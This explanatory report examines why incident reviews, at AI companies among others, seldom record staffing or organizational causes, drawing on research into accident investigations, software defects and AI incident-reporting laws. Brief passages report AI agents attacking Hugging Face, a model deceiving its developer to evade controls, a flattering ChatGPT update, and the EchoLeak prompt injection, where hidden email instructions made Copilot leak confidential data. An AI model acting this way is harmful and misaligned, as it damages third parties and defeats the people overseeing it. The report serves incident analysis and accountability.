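The *Columbia* board made 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA had to carry out before flying again, Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The most important organizational recommendation was to create an engineering authority independent of the shuttle programme, so that the managers responsible for the schedule could no longer waive its safety requirements. Hal Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the board, described the organizational cause as the loss of NASA's "system of checks and balances".

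NASA opened a centre in 2003 where engineers from outside a programme could test its technical judgements, and it removed the part of the tank's foam that had hit *Columbia*. On the first flight afterwards, in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off another part of the tank but missed the shuttle. This time NASA waited almost a year before launching again. The shuttle flew 22 missions after *Columbia* and retired in 2011 without another loss. That record is encouraging but doesn't prove that the organization improved. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, NASA would still have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 flights safely.

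## What studies of accident investigators have found

The *Columbia* board traced the accident's causes back to compromises NASA had made in 1972. Most reviewers stop far sooner. A small group of researchers has studied how they decide where to stop by comparing investigation manuals, questioning investigators about their work, and counting the causes and remedies in finished reports. Their evidence comes mainly from railways, nuclear plants and hospitals, so it can suggest but not prove why a review at an AI company stops at a configuration error.

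### Rasmussen's stop rules

Every cause has causes of its own, so an investigator could go on asking "why" for ever. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that investigators stop for practical reasons. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, list the three he described:

- The investigators lack the information to trace the causes any further.
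- They reach a familiar kind of fault that reasonably explains the accident.
- They reach a cause for which they have a cure.

Rasmussen (1991), in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, pointed out that where investigators stop looking for causes has ethical and legal implications. If a hospital's investigators stop at a nurse's mistake, the nurse looks responsible, but if they trace it back to the staff rota, the manager does.

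In an invented example of how the rules work, a bank's chatbot quotes out-of-date savings rates for a whole weekend. An engineer on the chatbot team writes the review, working backwards from the wrong answers.

| Steps back | Cause | Evidence the reviewer has | Remedy the reviewer can arrange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program that sends new rates to the chatbot stopped | An error message | Restart the program |
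| 2 | The program's security certificate, which proves its identity to other systems, had expired | The expiry date | Renew certificates automatically |
| 3 | The engineer who renewed it by hand every year had left, and nobody took over the task | Colleagues' memories | Give the task to somebody else |
| 4 | A hiring freeze had kept her job vacant | The announcement of the freeze, but nothing about what a successor would have done | None |
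| 5 | The bank had had a poor quarter | The published accounts | None |

The reviewer will probably stop at the expired certificate, because engineers know the problem well, the expiry date proves it, and automatic renewal will keep it from happening again. The hiring freeze can go unmentioned without anyone suppressing it, since technical causes tend to lie closest to a technical failure and the reviewer finds a satisfactory one first.

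A more persistent reviewer would get as far as the freeze. The announcement proves that it happened, but the reviewer would have little evidence that a successor would have known about the certificate and renewed it in time.

The reviewer can reasonably stop at the certificate, since automatic renewal works whether or not the bank hires anyone, but that fix doesn't cover any other jobs the engineer did by hand. Unlike the reviewer, a chief executive could exempt those jobs from the hiring freeze. A chief executive's review might not be much different, though, because they would also come to the certificate first.

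### Manuals, interviews and a survey in Sweden

Investigators might overlook organizational causes because their instructions don't mention them. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) compared the assumptions in eight investigation manuals. All eight treated an accident as the end of a complicated chain of causes. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that investigators find the kinds of cause their manual's model of accidents leads them to look for, then treat each as a separate problem to fix.

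The manuals generally told investigators to consider people, technology, organization and information. An investigator who followed one and still left out the organization must have had a reason other than the manual.

The same three researchers looked for such reasons by interviewing 22 investigators in Sweden for *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010): six from health care, four from road safety, and three each from railways, shipping, nuclear power and the workplace safety authority. Many investigations stopped at what the researchers call "preventable causes", those for which a practical remedy already existed, although investigators are supposed to identify the causes first and then choose remedies to match. This is an example of Rasmussen's third rule, and it means the available remedies partly determine which causes a report contains.

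Hutchinson's summary, also titled *What you find is not always what you fix*, lists some of the interviewees' rules of thumb for stopping an analysis. They stopped when they had checked off all the facts, when they could describe the chain of events, when they had gone three steps back from the accident, or when they had about five fixes. In the bank's case, the three-step rule would end the analysis at the engineer's departure, one step short of the hiring freeze.

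The interviewees also said they lacked time and had trouble reaching people outside their own company, a group that presumably includes former employees. Managers did not always welcome criticism, which made it harder to examine the managers' own influence. Some reports recommended changes that the organization had already been considering, so those recommendations are poor evidence of what caused the accident.

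According to Hutchinson, no interviewee named poor investigation methods as a constraint. That may be because the methods were good, or because people seldom notice the limits of a method they use every day.

Two years later, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues (2012) returned to the interviews in *Olycksutredning och sedan?* (roughly "Accident investigation, and then what?"). They wrote that the factors that cause accidents can also affect the investigation. For example, an investigator who is short of time will find it hard to discover that the staff were short of time too.

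They also described the resistance investigators meet when they propose remedies. The people who receive a recommendation may object to the cost, be unwilling to follow rules, demand a stronger justification or think safety isn't very important. Even a balanced investigation can become lopsided if the organization never accepts certain kinds of remedy. Extra staff cost money every year, so a recommendation to hire is likely to meet objections about cost.

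The survey evidence is more reassuring. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices* (Rollenhagen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2010) reports questionnaire responses from 108 Swedish investigators in health care, transport, nuclear power and the rescue services. Most thought their investigations were free from pressure to go in a particular direction. Most also thought senior managers had a fairly strong influence on safety, so a belief that management was unimportant doesn't explain why they overlooked it.

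These answers count against the idea that managers routinely tell investigators what to find. They are compatible with the interviews, because an investigator under no pressure can still have too little time or no practical remedy to offer. Respondents did say that investigations were rather short of staff and that work on remedies was brief and poorly supported. But investigators can't report pressure they don't notice, and those who had learned to avoid certain subjects might truthfully answer that nobody was steering them.

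Better methods don't seem to remove these constraints. In *A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)*, Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson (2022) looked at air traffic control, which has large safety departments and very few serious accidents. They note that even there, the pressures of everyday work affect how investigators apply advanced methods.

### Three independent railway boards

Outside investigators might be expected to do better, since they don't work for the managers they examine. Cedergren and Petersen came close to testing this. They read all 35 reports on railway accidents, excluding trams and subways, that the permanent, independent national investigation boards of three Scandinavian countries issued in 2008 and 2009. They picked out every sentence in each report's analysis section that described a cause, including conditions in which nothing had gone wrong, and assigned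 it to one of three levels.

| | Board A | Board B | Board C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| Median number of causes per report | 78 | 33 | 6 |
| Equipment, physical processes and staff actions | 72% | 68% | 78% |
| Company and management | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| Regulators, associations and government | 4% | 5% | 3% |

A second person coded about a third of the reports as a check. The two coders overlapped on 80% of the sentences they picked out as causes, and assigned 96% of those to the same level.

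The boards' reports differed enormously in detail, but the proportions of causes found at each level were much the same. Boards A and B used formal investigation methods and board C used no particular method, so the method seems to have had little effect on the level at which investigators found causes. This is discouraging for Shappell and Wiegmann's hope that a clear framework would draw attention to organizational errors, although three boards are too few for a strong test.

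Cedergren and Petersen found a more likely explanation when they interviewed two people from each board. Most investigators had technical or operational backgrounds, for example as train drivers, maintenance staff or traffic managers, and the researchers concluded that these investigators concentrated on what they knew best. No board had more than four dedicated railway investigators, and all the interviewees complained of too few resources. If Cedergren and Petersen are right, we would expect software postmortems to be mostly about software, because software engineers write them.

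The percentages come from counting sentences, which can exaggerate the attention that investigators gave to equipment, because a broken wheel may take ten sentences to explain and a manager's decision only one. Nobody knows what the right proportion would be. Companies and their managers still account for between a fifth and a quarter of the causes, so the boards did not ignore them. Cedergren and Petersen didn't count staffing separately, although their instructions to coders covered shortages of time and money.

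They also object to reports that mention the organization only in the recommendations. A remedy may well fail if nobody has analysed the conditions in which it has to work. OpenAI's new escalation rules are open to this criticism, because OpenAI published them without explaining why its staff had let the agents continue in June.

*Learning from accident investigations*, a related comparison of railway reports from three countries, found that about half of all recommendations were aimed at human factors. That term could cover anything from a reminder to drivers to a change in working hours, so the figure doesn't show how often the boards asked for more staff.

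### Nuclear plants and the single root cause

Nuclear power companies, like software companies, investigate their own incidents, but under closer supervision. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Identifying and Overcoming Barriers to Effective Consideration of Human and Organisational Factors* (2011) records a workshop on why these investigations miss organizational causes. The agency first surveyed people experienced in root cause analysis and received 26 replies from 11 countries. In September 2009 it brought 17 specialists from plants, regulators and other organizations to Paris for two days. The agency cites an estimate that human and organizational factors account for 60 to 80% of the industry's incidents, but found that analysts still tended to concentrate on technical problems.

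Several of the participants' explanations would apply to an AI company:

- Senior managers usually approve the reviews, but they seldom have training in human factors and may be part of the problem.
- Most investigators have another job, and that work piles up while they investigate.
- An organizational finding may need more evidence than a technical one, because readers tend to regard it as subjective.
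- Organizational remedies take a long time to show results, which leads people to doubt the diagnosis.

It is partly fair for reviewers to demand more evidence for staffing causes, because saying that a team was overstretched is much easier than showing that this made a difference. But if they require three pieces of evidence for a staffing cause and only one for a software fault, their reports will include too few staffing causes even when everyone is honest.

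For less serious events, some plants use a quick assessment in which one person typically applies one analytical tool. The specialists thought this unlikely to identify organizational problems. It is meant to fix the current fault rather than prevent others with similar causes. Someone who reviewed many of these assessments together might notice a pattern, but the plant would have to give them time to do so.

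Regulators can hinder or help the reporting of organizational causes. Some participants said companies play down problems in reports to regulators because the regulator may take action or the press may obtain the report. Others had seen regulators point out organizational causes that the company had missed, mostly in countries where regulators and companies talk regularly. Organizations whose regulators required them to employ human-factors specialists also tended to include such specialists on their investigation teams.

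Reviews do sometimes identify staffing problems, according to an extensive study of root cause analyses that Atoosa Thunem, of the OECD's Halden Reactor Project in Norway, described to the workshop. Analysts often cited workers' incompetence or lack of experience as a cause. When they named organizational problems, these were typically matters such as insufficient resources and unclear responsibilities. They rarely asked why these problems existed. Similarly, in February 2025 Igor Babuschkin mentioned that an employee was unused to xAI's culture but did not say how the company had prepared that person.

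John Carroll, an MIT researcher who studied incident reviews at nuclear plants, described what he called "root cause seduction" in his 1995 paper *Incident Reviews in High-Hazard Industries*. People like to find a single cause because it offers a single fix and restores their sense of control. A staffing shortage is a poor candidate because it is only ever a contributing factor. If a review form has one box for the root cause, the reviewer will enter the software fault, even when they know the team was short of people.

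Carroll also thought that reviewers look for causes that fit the solutions they have, and prefer explanations their readers will accept. *Problem Investigation in High-Hazard Industries* (Carroll, Hatakenaka and Rudolph, 2002) surveyed members of 27 investigation teams at three nuclear plants and the managers who received their reports. The teams had to explain causes and propose remedies to management, so a team that wanted to blame understaffing had to convince the managers who could have hired more staff.

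### Hospitals

Hospitals have produced the largest body of self-reviews. Since the late 1990s the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has expected them to carry out a root cause analysis whenever a patient unexpectedly dies or suffers serious harm.

Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, examined 302 root cause analyses conducted over eight years at one large American teaching hospital. Only 106 proposed any remedies. The most common was training, at 20% of the remedies, followed by process changes at 19.6% and reminders of existing policy at 15.2%. Some kinds of incident kept happening despite repeated reviews.

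Patient-safety specialists consider training and policy reminders weak because they depend on people's memory and attention. A widely used scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs ranks such remedies lowest, extra staff and lighter workloads in the middle, and physical changes that make an error impossible highest. Two of the hospital's three favourite remedies therefore rank below hiring, but a ward that has no authority to create a job can still arrange a training session by itself within a week.

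This evidence covers the remedies that teams recommended, not the causes they found. A team might have found that a ward was short of nurses and still recommended training because it expected managers to refuse anything else. The evidence also comes from only one hospital, and Kellogg and colleagues judged the remedies by type rather than by measuring their effects.

Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) argue in *The problem with root cause analysis* that the method's name is misleading because it encourages people to look for one cause. They also say that hospital reviewers often lack the training of professional accident investigators, and work under time pressure among colleagues whose relationships and rank can influence what the reviewers write. They also criticise hospitals' tendency to analyse incidents one at a time.

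That last habit makes staffing problems especially hard to detect. Suppose that a shortage of nurses raises the risk of a medication error from 1% to 2% per shift. Half of the errors on short-staffed shifts would then be due to the shortage, but nothing about any single error would show whether it was one of them. A reviewer who studied one error could always find a more definite cause, such as two similar labels, and would see the effect of the shortage only by comparing many shifts.

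Hospitals do name staffing quite often, though. In *Health Care at the Crossroads* (2002), the Joint Commission reported that inadequate nurse staffing was a factor in 24% of the 1,609 serious incidents in its records. That figure is not a reliable measure of how often understaffing harms patients, because hospitals were largely free to decide which incidents to report and the commission was arguing for action on a national shortage of nurses. But it does show that hospitals can name staffing as a cause when they review their own incidents, and that they have done so in many cases.

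Rasmussen's rules suggest why hospitals might find it easier than software companies to identify understaffing as a cause. A hospital records how many nurses worked each shift and usually has a target to compare with that number. Understaffing is also a familiar explanation in hospitals, and a ward manager can at least ask for temporary nurses. A software company knows who was on call, but it seldom has an agreed figure for how many engineers a system needs, and temporary engineers wouldn't know the system. On this account, the lack of an agreed figure is part of why technology companies' reviews omit staffing causes.

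### The Capital One ruling and lawyers' influence

Lawyers can also affect what a reviewer writes, or whether anyone writes a review. American law gives companies two main protections. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communication with a lawyer to get legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. A report written only to help engineers prevent the next incident doesn't obviously qualify for either.

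In 2019, a hacker obtained personal data on about 106 million people from Capital One, an American bank. The bank's outside law firm engaged the security company Mandiant to investigate, and Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers. Customers suing Capital One demanded a copy. In May 2020, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, and a district judge upheld the order the following month.

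The court based its ruling on the finding that Capital One would have obtained much the same report even if nobody had threatened to sue. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for this kind of work before the breach, and the new agreement described nearly the same services but put the lawyers in charge. Capital One had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants, which suggested that the report served ordinary business purposes.

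A cautious lawyer could conclude from this that the company should hire a different investigator for the lawsuit, define the work narrowly and show the report to as few people as possible. Each of these steps makes it harder for the company to learn from the incident. Showing the report to fewer people also goes against Google's advice on sharing postmortems.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that many lawyers do take such precautions. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), they conducted more than 60 interviews with people who deal with data breaches, including lawyers, technical investigators and insurers. Lawyers often directed the investigation, restricted contact between the investigators and the company's staff, and limited who could see the conclusions. Some told investigators to leave out recommendations, and some asked them not to write a final report. The interviews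 show that these practices exist and are well known in the trade, but not what share of breaches they affect.

Legal caution explains why some companies publish no report better than it explains why others publish reports that cover only technical causes. A plaintiff could use the sentence "managers knew that the team was too small" to suggest negligence, but could do the same with "the company had not installed a security update for two years". Lawyers have reason to cut both, so if a company publishes its technical failings in detail and says nothing about its staff, legal caution is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lawyers also don't always protect management. The law firm Quinn Emanuel harshly criticized Cruise's leaders in its report on the company.

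After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike partly to assist outside lawyers. OpenAI says its outside advisers helped identify changes to policies and procedures as well as technology, so they may have looked at how its staff responded. The lawyers' involvement alone doesn't show that anyone removed a finding from the published report. To show that, an outsider would need to see an earlier draft, as the Financial Times did in the Amazon case, where someone had deleted a reference to AI.

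## Whether turnover and reorganization make software fail more often

Leaving turnover and reorganization out of incident reviews matters only if they make software fail. Researchers have looked for an effect by comparing thousands of pieces of software, which reviewers of a single incident can't do. They found that facts about an organization can predict failures well, but their results conflict on whether departures do any harm.

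### Predicting failures in Windows Vista

*The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, 2008) tested whether Microsoft's records of its staff and their edits could show which binaries in Windows Vista would fail in the first six months after release. Binaries are compiled files, such as programs and the libraries they share. Vista, an operating system with more than 50 million lines of code, had 3,404 of them.

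They devised eight measures and illustrated them with an imaginary binary at a company of 100 people.

| Measure | Value in the example | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who edited the binary and are still at the company | 32 | More people have to coordinate |
| Engineers who edited it and have left | 0 | Their successors may not know the reasons behind the code |
| Number of edits | 250 | Frequent changes suggest unstable code |
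| Position of the manager whose staff made more than 75% of the edits | Two levels below a division head | A manager close to the code can better judge a risky fix |
| That manager's staff as a share of the division | 7 of 30 | A small group coordinates more easily |
| Edits that came from the manager's division | 200 of 250 | People in one division share goals and habits |
| Editing engineers who report to the manager | 5 of 32 | Outsiders are more likely to misunderstand the goals |
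| Divisions that each made more than 10% of the edits | 2 | With many contributors, nobody may be in charge |

Nagappan and colleagues built a statistical model from a random two-thirds of the binaries and used it to predict which of the rest were failure-prone. On average over 50 repetitions, 87% of the binaries the model flagged were failure-prone (its precision), and it flagged 84% of all the failure-prone binaries (its recall).

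They then compared this model with five others that used measures of the code and its testing. In *Merits of Organizational Metrics in Defect Prediction* (2015), Caglayan, Turhan and colleagues later repeated much of this work using 1.5 million lines of code from a commercial database system.

| Basis of the model | Vista: precision | Vista: recall | Database: precision | Database: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
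| Organizational measures | 86.2% | 84.0% | 66.2% | 73.1% |
| Amount and frequency of code changes | 78.6% | 79.9% | 62.9% | 61.6% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% | 61.0% | 80.9% |
| Dependencies between parts | 74.4% | 69.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Share of the code that tests cover | 83.8% | 54.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% | 99.0% |

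The organizational measures gave the best results on both counts for Vista, but earlier bugs were a better predictor for the database. Caglayan and colleagues think this is most likely because they made predictions for individual functions, which are much smaller than binaries. Even for Vista, another method soon did better. *Change Bursts as Defect Predictors* (2010) reports precision and recall well above 90% from looking for code that engineers had changed repeatedly in a short period. The organization may still matter, because a deadline or confusion over ownership could cause a burst of changes.

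The Vista study is weaker evidence about departures than about organization in general. All eight measures improved the model, including the number of engineers who had left. But the paper doesn't report how much departures improved it, or whether binaries with more departures failed more often after accounting for the other measures. Caglayan and colleagues couldn't test this measure because nobody left the database project during the period they studied. The organizational model and the model based on code changes both include the number of edits, so some of the organizational model's success may come from how often the code was edited.

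### Departures and newcomers

Audris Mockus examined departures directly in a 2010 study of a large telephone-switching system at Avaya, a communications company. According to Aranda's summary in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (2011), customers were more likely to report defects after recent departures, and quality was also lower close to an organizational change. Newcomers didn't seem to increase defects, perhaps because they start with simple tasks.

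The technical complexity of the code mattered most in Mockus's study, but his measures of organizational change explained over 20% of the variance in how fault-prone different pieces of code were. This doesn't mean that departures caused a fifth of the defects.

Departures could plausibly do harm through lost knowledge. *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (Rigby, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier research in which the people who maintained abandoned code were less productive and more likely to make mistakes. In *Balanced Knowledge Distribution among Software Development Teams* (2022), interviews with 27 practitioners and managers at three companies suggested that a temporary absence can do as much damage as a permanent one, because the expert isn't there when a new problem needs solving. Cruise faced this when the employee who had set up its reporting system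 was on holiday.

Two other studies, both from 2015, looked for the same pattern elsewhere and didn't find it. Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby applied Mockus's approach to Google's Chrome browser in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*. Foucault, Palyart and colleagues studied five open-source projects in *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*.

| Software | People leaving | People joining |
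|---|---|---|
| Avaya's switching system | More defects | No apparent increase |
| Google Chrome | Fewer defects | Fewer defects |
| Five open-source projects | No clear relationship | More bug fixes |

Circumstances may explain why the results at Avaya and Chrome differ. Layoffs were common at Avaya at the time and the company was experimenting with outsourcing, while Chrome's team was growing quickly. Losing an engineer probably does less harm when several colleagues know the same code and the company is hiring. Donadelli and colleagues called the Chrome result unexpected, and it depends on a statistical adjustment for the number of people who shared each part of the code. They also found that code had more defects when the people working on it had less expertise, in line with most earlier research. The Chrome study is therefore evidence against blaming departures, but it is also a reason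 to ask how well people knew the code.

In the open-source study, Foucault and colleagues defined newcomers as people who had contributed to a project in the six months before a release but not in the six months before that, and leavers as people who had contributed only in the earlier period. For each part of a project, they compared how much code each group had changed with how many bug fixes that part later needed relative to its size. In three of the five projects, parts where newcomers had been more active clearly needed more fixes.

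Foucault and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that the newcomers wrote the bugs. In four of the five projects, the activity of people who had stayed was also clearly associated with bug fixes. Some parts of a project may attract more work of every kind, and with it more mistakes and repairs. The researchers tried to separate the effect of newcomers from other influences, such as the size of each part, but got no usable result.

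Even the association with newcomers is fragile. *Oops!...I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis with four other programs for extracting data from a project's history. Only one supported the original conclusion. With the other three, the association was clear in just two of the five projects. The programs differed in small ways, and two of them missed most of one project because some of its Python files lacked the usual .py ending. Newcomers may still have an effect, since many of the estimates pointed in the original direction. But the finding can disappear when a different program extracts the data, so it is a poor basis for blaming a new employee.

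Reorganization has received less attention than departures. Its closest equivalent in open source is a developer's move from one part of a project to another. *Developer Turnover in Open-Source Software*, an early draft by Foucault, Teyton and colleagues covering three projects, found that such moves improved quality, but the later study of five projects found almost no effect. Volunteers mostly choose their own moves, whereas an employee may have no say in a reorganization, so neither result transfers easily to a company. Findings also conflict on spreading a team over several sites. Mockus found that it lowered quality, while *Does distributed development affect software quality?* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009) found negligible differences for Windows Vista.

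Open-source projects may also be too different from companies to settle the matter. Foucault and colleagues found that at least 80% of developers in their five successful projects were newcomers or leavers at any time. In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) examined 36,464 projects and found that almost 90% had at some point lost all their core developers, the few people on whom a project most depends. The title calls the idea that such losses are critical a myth, but only 27% of those projects attracted a new core developer. Nourry and colleagues also measured whether projects survived, which does not show how many defects their software had.

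### Other explanations for the same numbers

None of these researchers could decide at random who would leave. Prikladnicki (2024), in *Please Don't Go*, identified 19 reasons why software engineers quit, and some reasons for leaving may also affect the software. A relationship between departures and defects could therefore arise in several ways:

- Engineers may leave a product because it keeps failing and they are tired of repairing it at night. The failures would then be causing the departures.
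- Managers may cut both staff and testing on a product they no longer care about. More failures would follow, but the loss of testing might be responsible.
- A company may give its most difficult code to its most experienced people. Their code could then have more defects than a beginner's, which would make experience look harmful.

Counting bug fixes can also hide a real effect of turnover. Foucault and colleagues used this measure because they considered other records of bugs unreliable. But if the only person who understood a piece of code has left, its bugs may go unfixed, and the code will look better than it is. Nourry and colleagues cite a study of 174 open-source projects, which found that projects with higher turnover tended to fix bugs more slowly.

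Researchers could learn more from departures unrelated to the software, such as when a company closes an office because its lease has run out. They would still need to know whether people were laid off or resigned, which the Vista measure, for instance, does not distinguish.

The defect data in all these studies also date from 2015 or earlier, before AI wrote much code, so they can't settle the argument over Amazon's layoffs, which coincided with the arrival of AI tools. An expert's departure might do less harm if an AI tool can explain unfamiliar code. But AI might also let a small team take on more code than its members understand, and then losing one person could do more harm.

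### An invented calculation

Suppose, though, that departures do cause some failures, as in these invented figures.

| | Stable teams | Teams with recent departures |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 300 | 300 |
| Share of releases that fail | 4% | 6% |
| Failures | 12 | 18 |
| Failures expected without the departures | 12 | 12 |
| Extra failures | 0 | 6 |

If the two groups of teams are otherwise alike, departures are responsible for six of the 18 failures in the second group, or one in three. But if the teams that lost people also had older software, the software's age might account for all six.

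The share of six in 18 is also correct only if departures never prevent a failure. If a careless engineer's departure prevented two failures, the other departures must have caused eight to bring the total to 18. The share of failures caused by departures would then be eight in 18, even though the totals are the same.

Suppose a different engineer reviews each of the 18 failures. As with the medication errors on short-staffed hospital shifts, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether a failure was one of the extra six. Without further evidence, the chance that it would have happened anyway is two in three. If reviewers list only causes that probably made the difference, all 18 will leave out the departures. Each decision is reasonable, but an executive who reads all the reviews will conclude that departures caused no failures, when they caused six.

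Under that rule, a reviewer could list departures as a cause on the statistics alone only if they more than doubled the failure rate, to above 8%. Sometimes there is better evidence. For example, a colleague may remember that the departed engineer used to catch exactly this mistake, as in the invented case of the chatbot filter.

### Recording staffing facts without calling them causes

Reviews should therefore record staff departures without calling them causes. Nobody can prove the effect of staffing in a single case, which is the best defence of omitting it, but nobody can later count departures that reviewers didn't record.

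A reviewer could write that two of the team's six engineers had left in the previous six months, that the person who approved the change had worked on the system for three weeks, and that it is unknown whether either fact contributed to the incident. Australia's transport investigators already separate weaknesses they find from factors that contributed to an accident. A company might keep these details in an internal database and out of the public write-up to protect its staff's privacy.

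However, the company also needs the same facts about releases that didn't fail, because incident reviews cover only failures. In the example, 18 of the 30 failures, or 60%, followed departures. That suggests a problem only because departures preceded half of all releases. If they had preceded 60% of releases, the same reviews would be no evidence of harm.

Nagappan and colleagues used seven years of Microsoft's records to work out how much experience Vista's engineers had. On average, 31 engineers worked on each binary that had existed in an earlier version of Windows. Only two of them had changed the same binary for Windows Server 2003, the previous release, and 14 had never contributed code to a released version of Windows. A company that keeps similar records could calculate these figures for every release without asking a reviewer to judge anyone.

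Detecting an effect of departures on software failures would take a lot of releases. Even if departures made no difference and every team failed in 5% of its releases, chance alone would produce a gap of at least six failures between two groups of 300 releases more than a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between failure rates of 4% and 6% by the usual statistical standard, a company would need about 1,900 releases in each group. A large software company could reach that number by counting minor failures. Serious AI incidents are too rare to study this way, and minor failures may have different causes.

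## What reporting rules and proposed methods ask companies to disclose

Few companies publish staffing facts voluntarily, but a government could require them to report such facts after an incident. California, New York and the European Union all have rules on reporting AI incidents. California and New York ask for so little that a company can complete its report without explaining why the incident happened.

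### Four fields in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. CounselStack, an online legal library, reproduces the section on reporting, under which the state's form must ask for four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a "critical safety incident";
- "a short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with the company's internal use of a model.

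None of these fields is about causes. A company could mention an understaffed team in its short and plain statement, but it isn't required to. If it learns more after filing, it can choose whether to send an amended report.

New York's RAISE Act has the same four fields, as the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) shows. Once the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes fines for large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to report an incident, and up to $3 million for later ones. That rule does not penalize a company for filing a brief report if the report is truthful and on time.

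The public won't see the reports in either state, because both laws exempt them from public-records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services may send them, possibly redacted, to the legislature, the governor and other agencies, according to CalMatters (2025). The office must also produce an annual summary that identifies no company. The first is due on 1 January 2027, and New York's first summary is due a year later.

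Many serious incidents won't lead to a report. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined whether OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. California, New York and Illinois share the same definition of a critical safety incident. It has four categories, three of which require actual harm such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena thought this last condition was the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

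California's officials agreed that the law didn't apply. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI therefore published its report voluntarily and could choose its scope. The state's attorney general has since announced an investigation, which isn't limited to the four fields and could examine what employees knew and when. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI now wanted a stronger law.

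### Root-cause analysis in the European Union

The European Union asks for more in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they will meet their duties under the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must report the chain of events, the model's involvement, their corrective actions and a root-cause analysis. They send a first report within two to 15 days, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. That schedule leaves time to interview people and find out who was on the team.

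It's less clear that companies will use the time in this way. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the code, which called for a description of the outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation". A company could trace those factors to a rushed launch, but a software engineer would more naturally take the phrase to mean prompts and training data. They also noted at the time that the EU had not explained how to conduct a root-cause analysis.

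Article 73 of the AI Act covers a different group of products, the "high-risk" systems used in areas such as hiring and education. Providers must report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. A provider can do all of this without looking beyond the faulty product.

| Rule | Root-cause analysis | Organization or staffing | Who receives the report | Status in December 2026 |
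|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not required | No field | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not required | No field | The state's new AI office | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Required | Not among the items in the Future of Life Institute's summary | The relevant authorities | Applies to companies that signed |

New York could most easily add questions about the team. Under the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), the AI office may consider further requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information". The office could therefore ask for a second, fuller report that includes these questions once an emergency is over.

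### A framework for incidents involving AI agents

Better forms would need a better idea of what to look for. Ezell and colleagues offered one in 2025, dividing the causes of AI agent incidents into three groups:

- System factors are choices made in building the agent, including its training data, the methods used to train it, its system prompt and the software that connects it to its tools.
- Contextual factors are the circumstances in which it works, such as a vague task, a faulty tool or a web page containing malicious instructions.
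- Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent does with its information. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a sound plan incorrectly.

They apply this to EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The system factor was software that neither filtered out the instructions nor blocked the harmful output. The contextual factor was a malicious message in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for the user's request, or recognized it as suspicious and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need logs of what Copilot read and wrote, its reasoning text, and a record of changes to its defences.

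Ezell and colleagues modeled their framework on HFACS, but their chain of causes begins with the design of the agent. None of the 46 factors in their appendix concerns the developer's managers or staff. An investigator could use the framework to establish that Copilot's filter was inadequate, but it wouldn't prompt them to ask whether anyone had time to improve the filter.

For example, they quote OpenAI's explanation that several training changes had combined badly in the update that made ChatGPT flattering, and they class this as a system factor. They don't mention that OpenAI launched the update despite its testers' unease, a decision that has no obvious place in the three groups.

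Ezell and colleagues studied agents rather than companies, and they say their list is incomplete. Someone could add a fourth group for organizational causes without changing the other three. The records they want companies to keep would also help, because a log of changes to a model could easily include which team made each change and how long its members had worked on that model.

### METR's proposal for independent investigations

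METR, the nonprofit that later examined OpenAI's agents, published its proposal on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents defy their users' intentions, and independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 such incidents across the industry.

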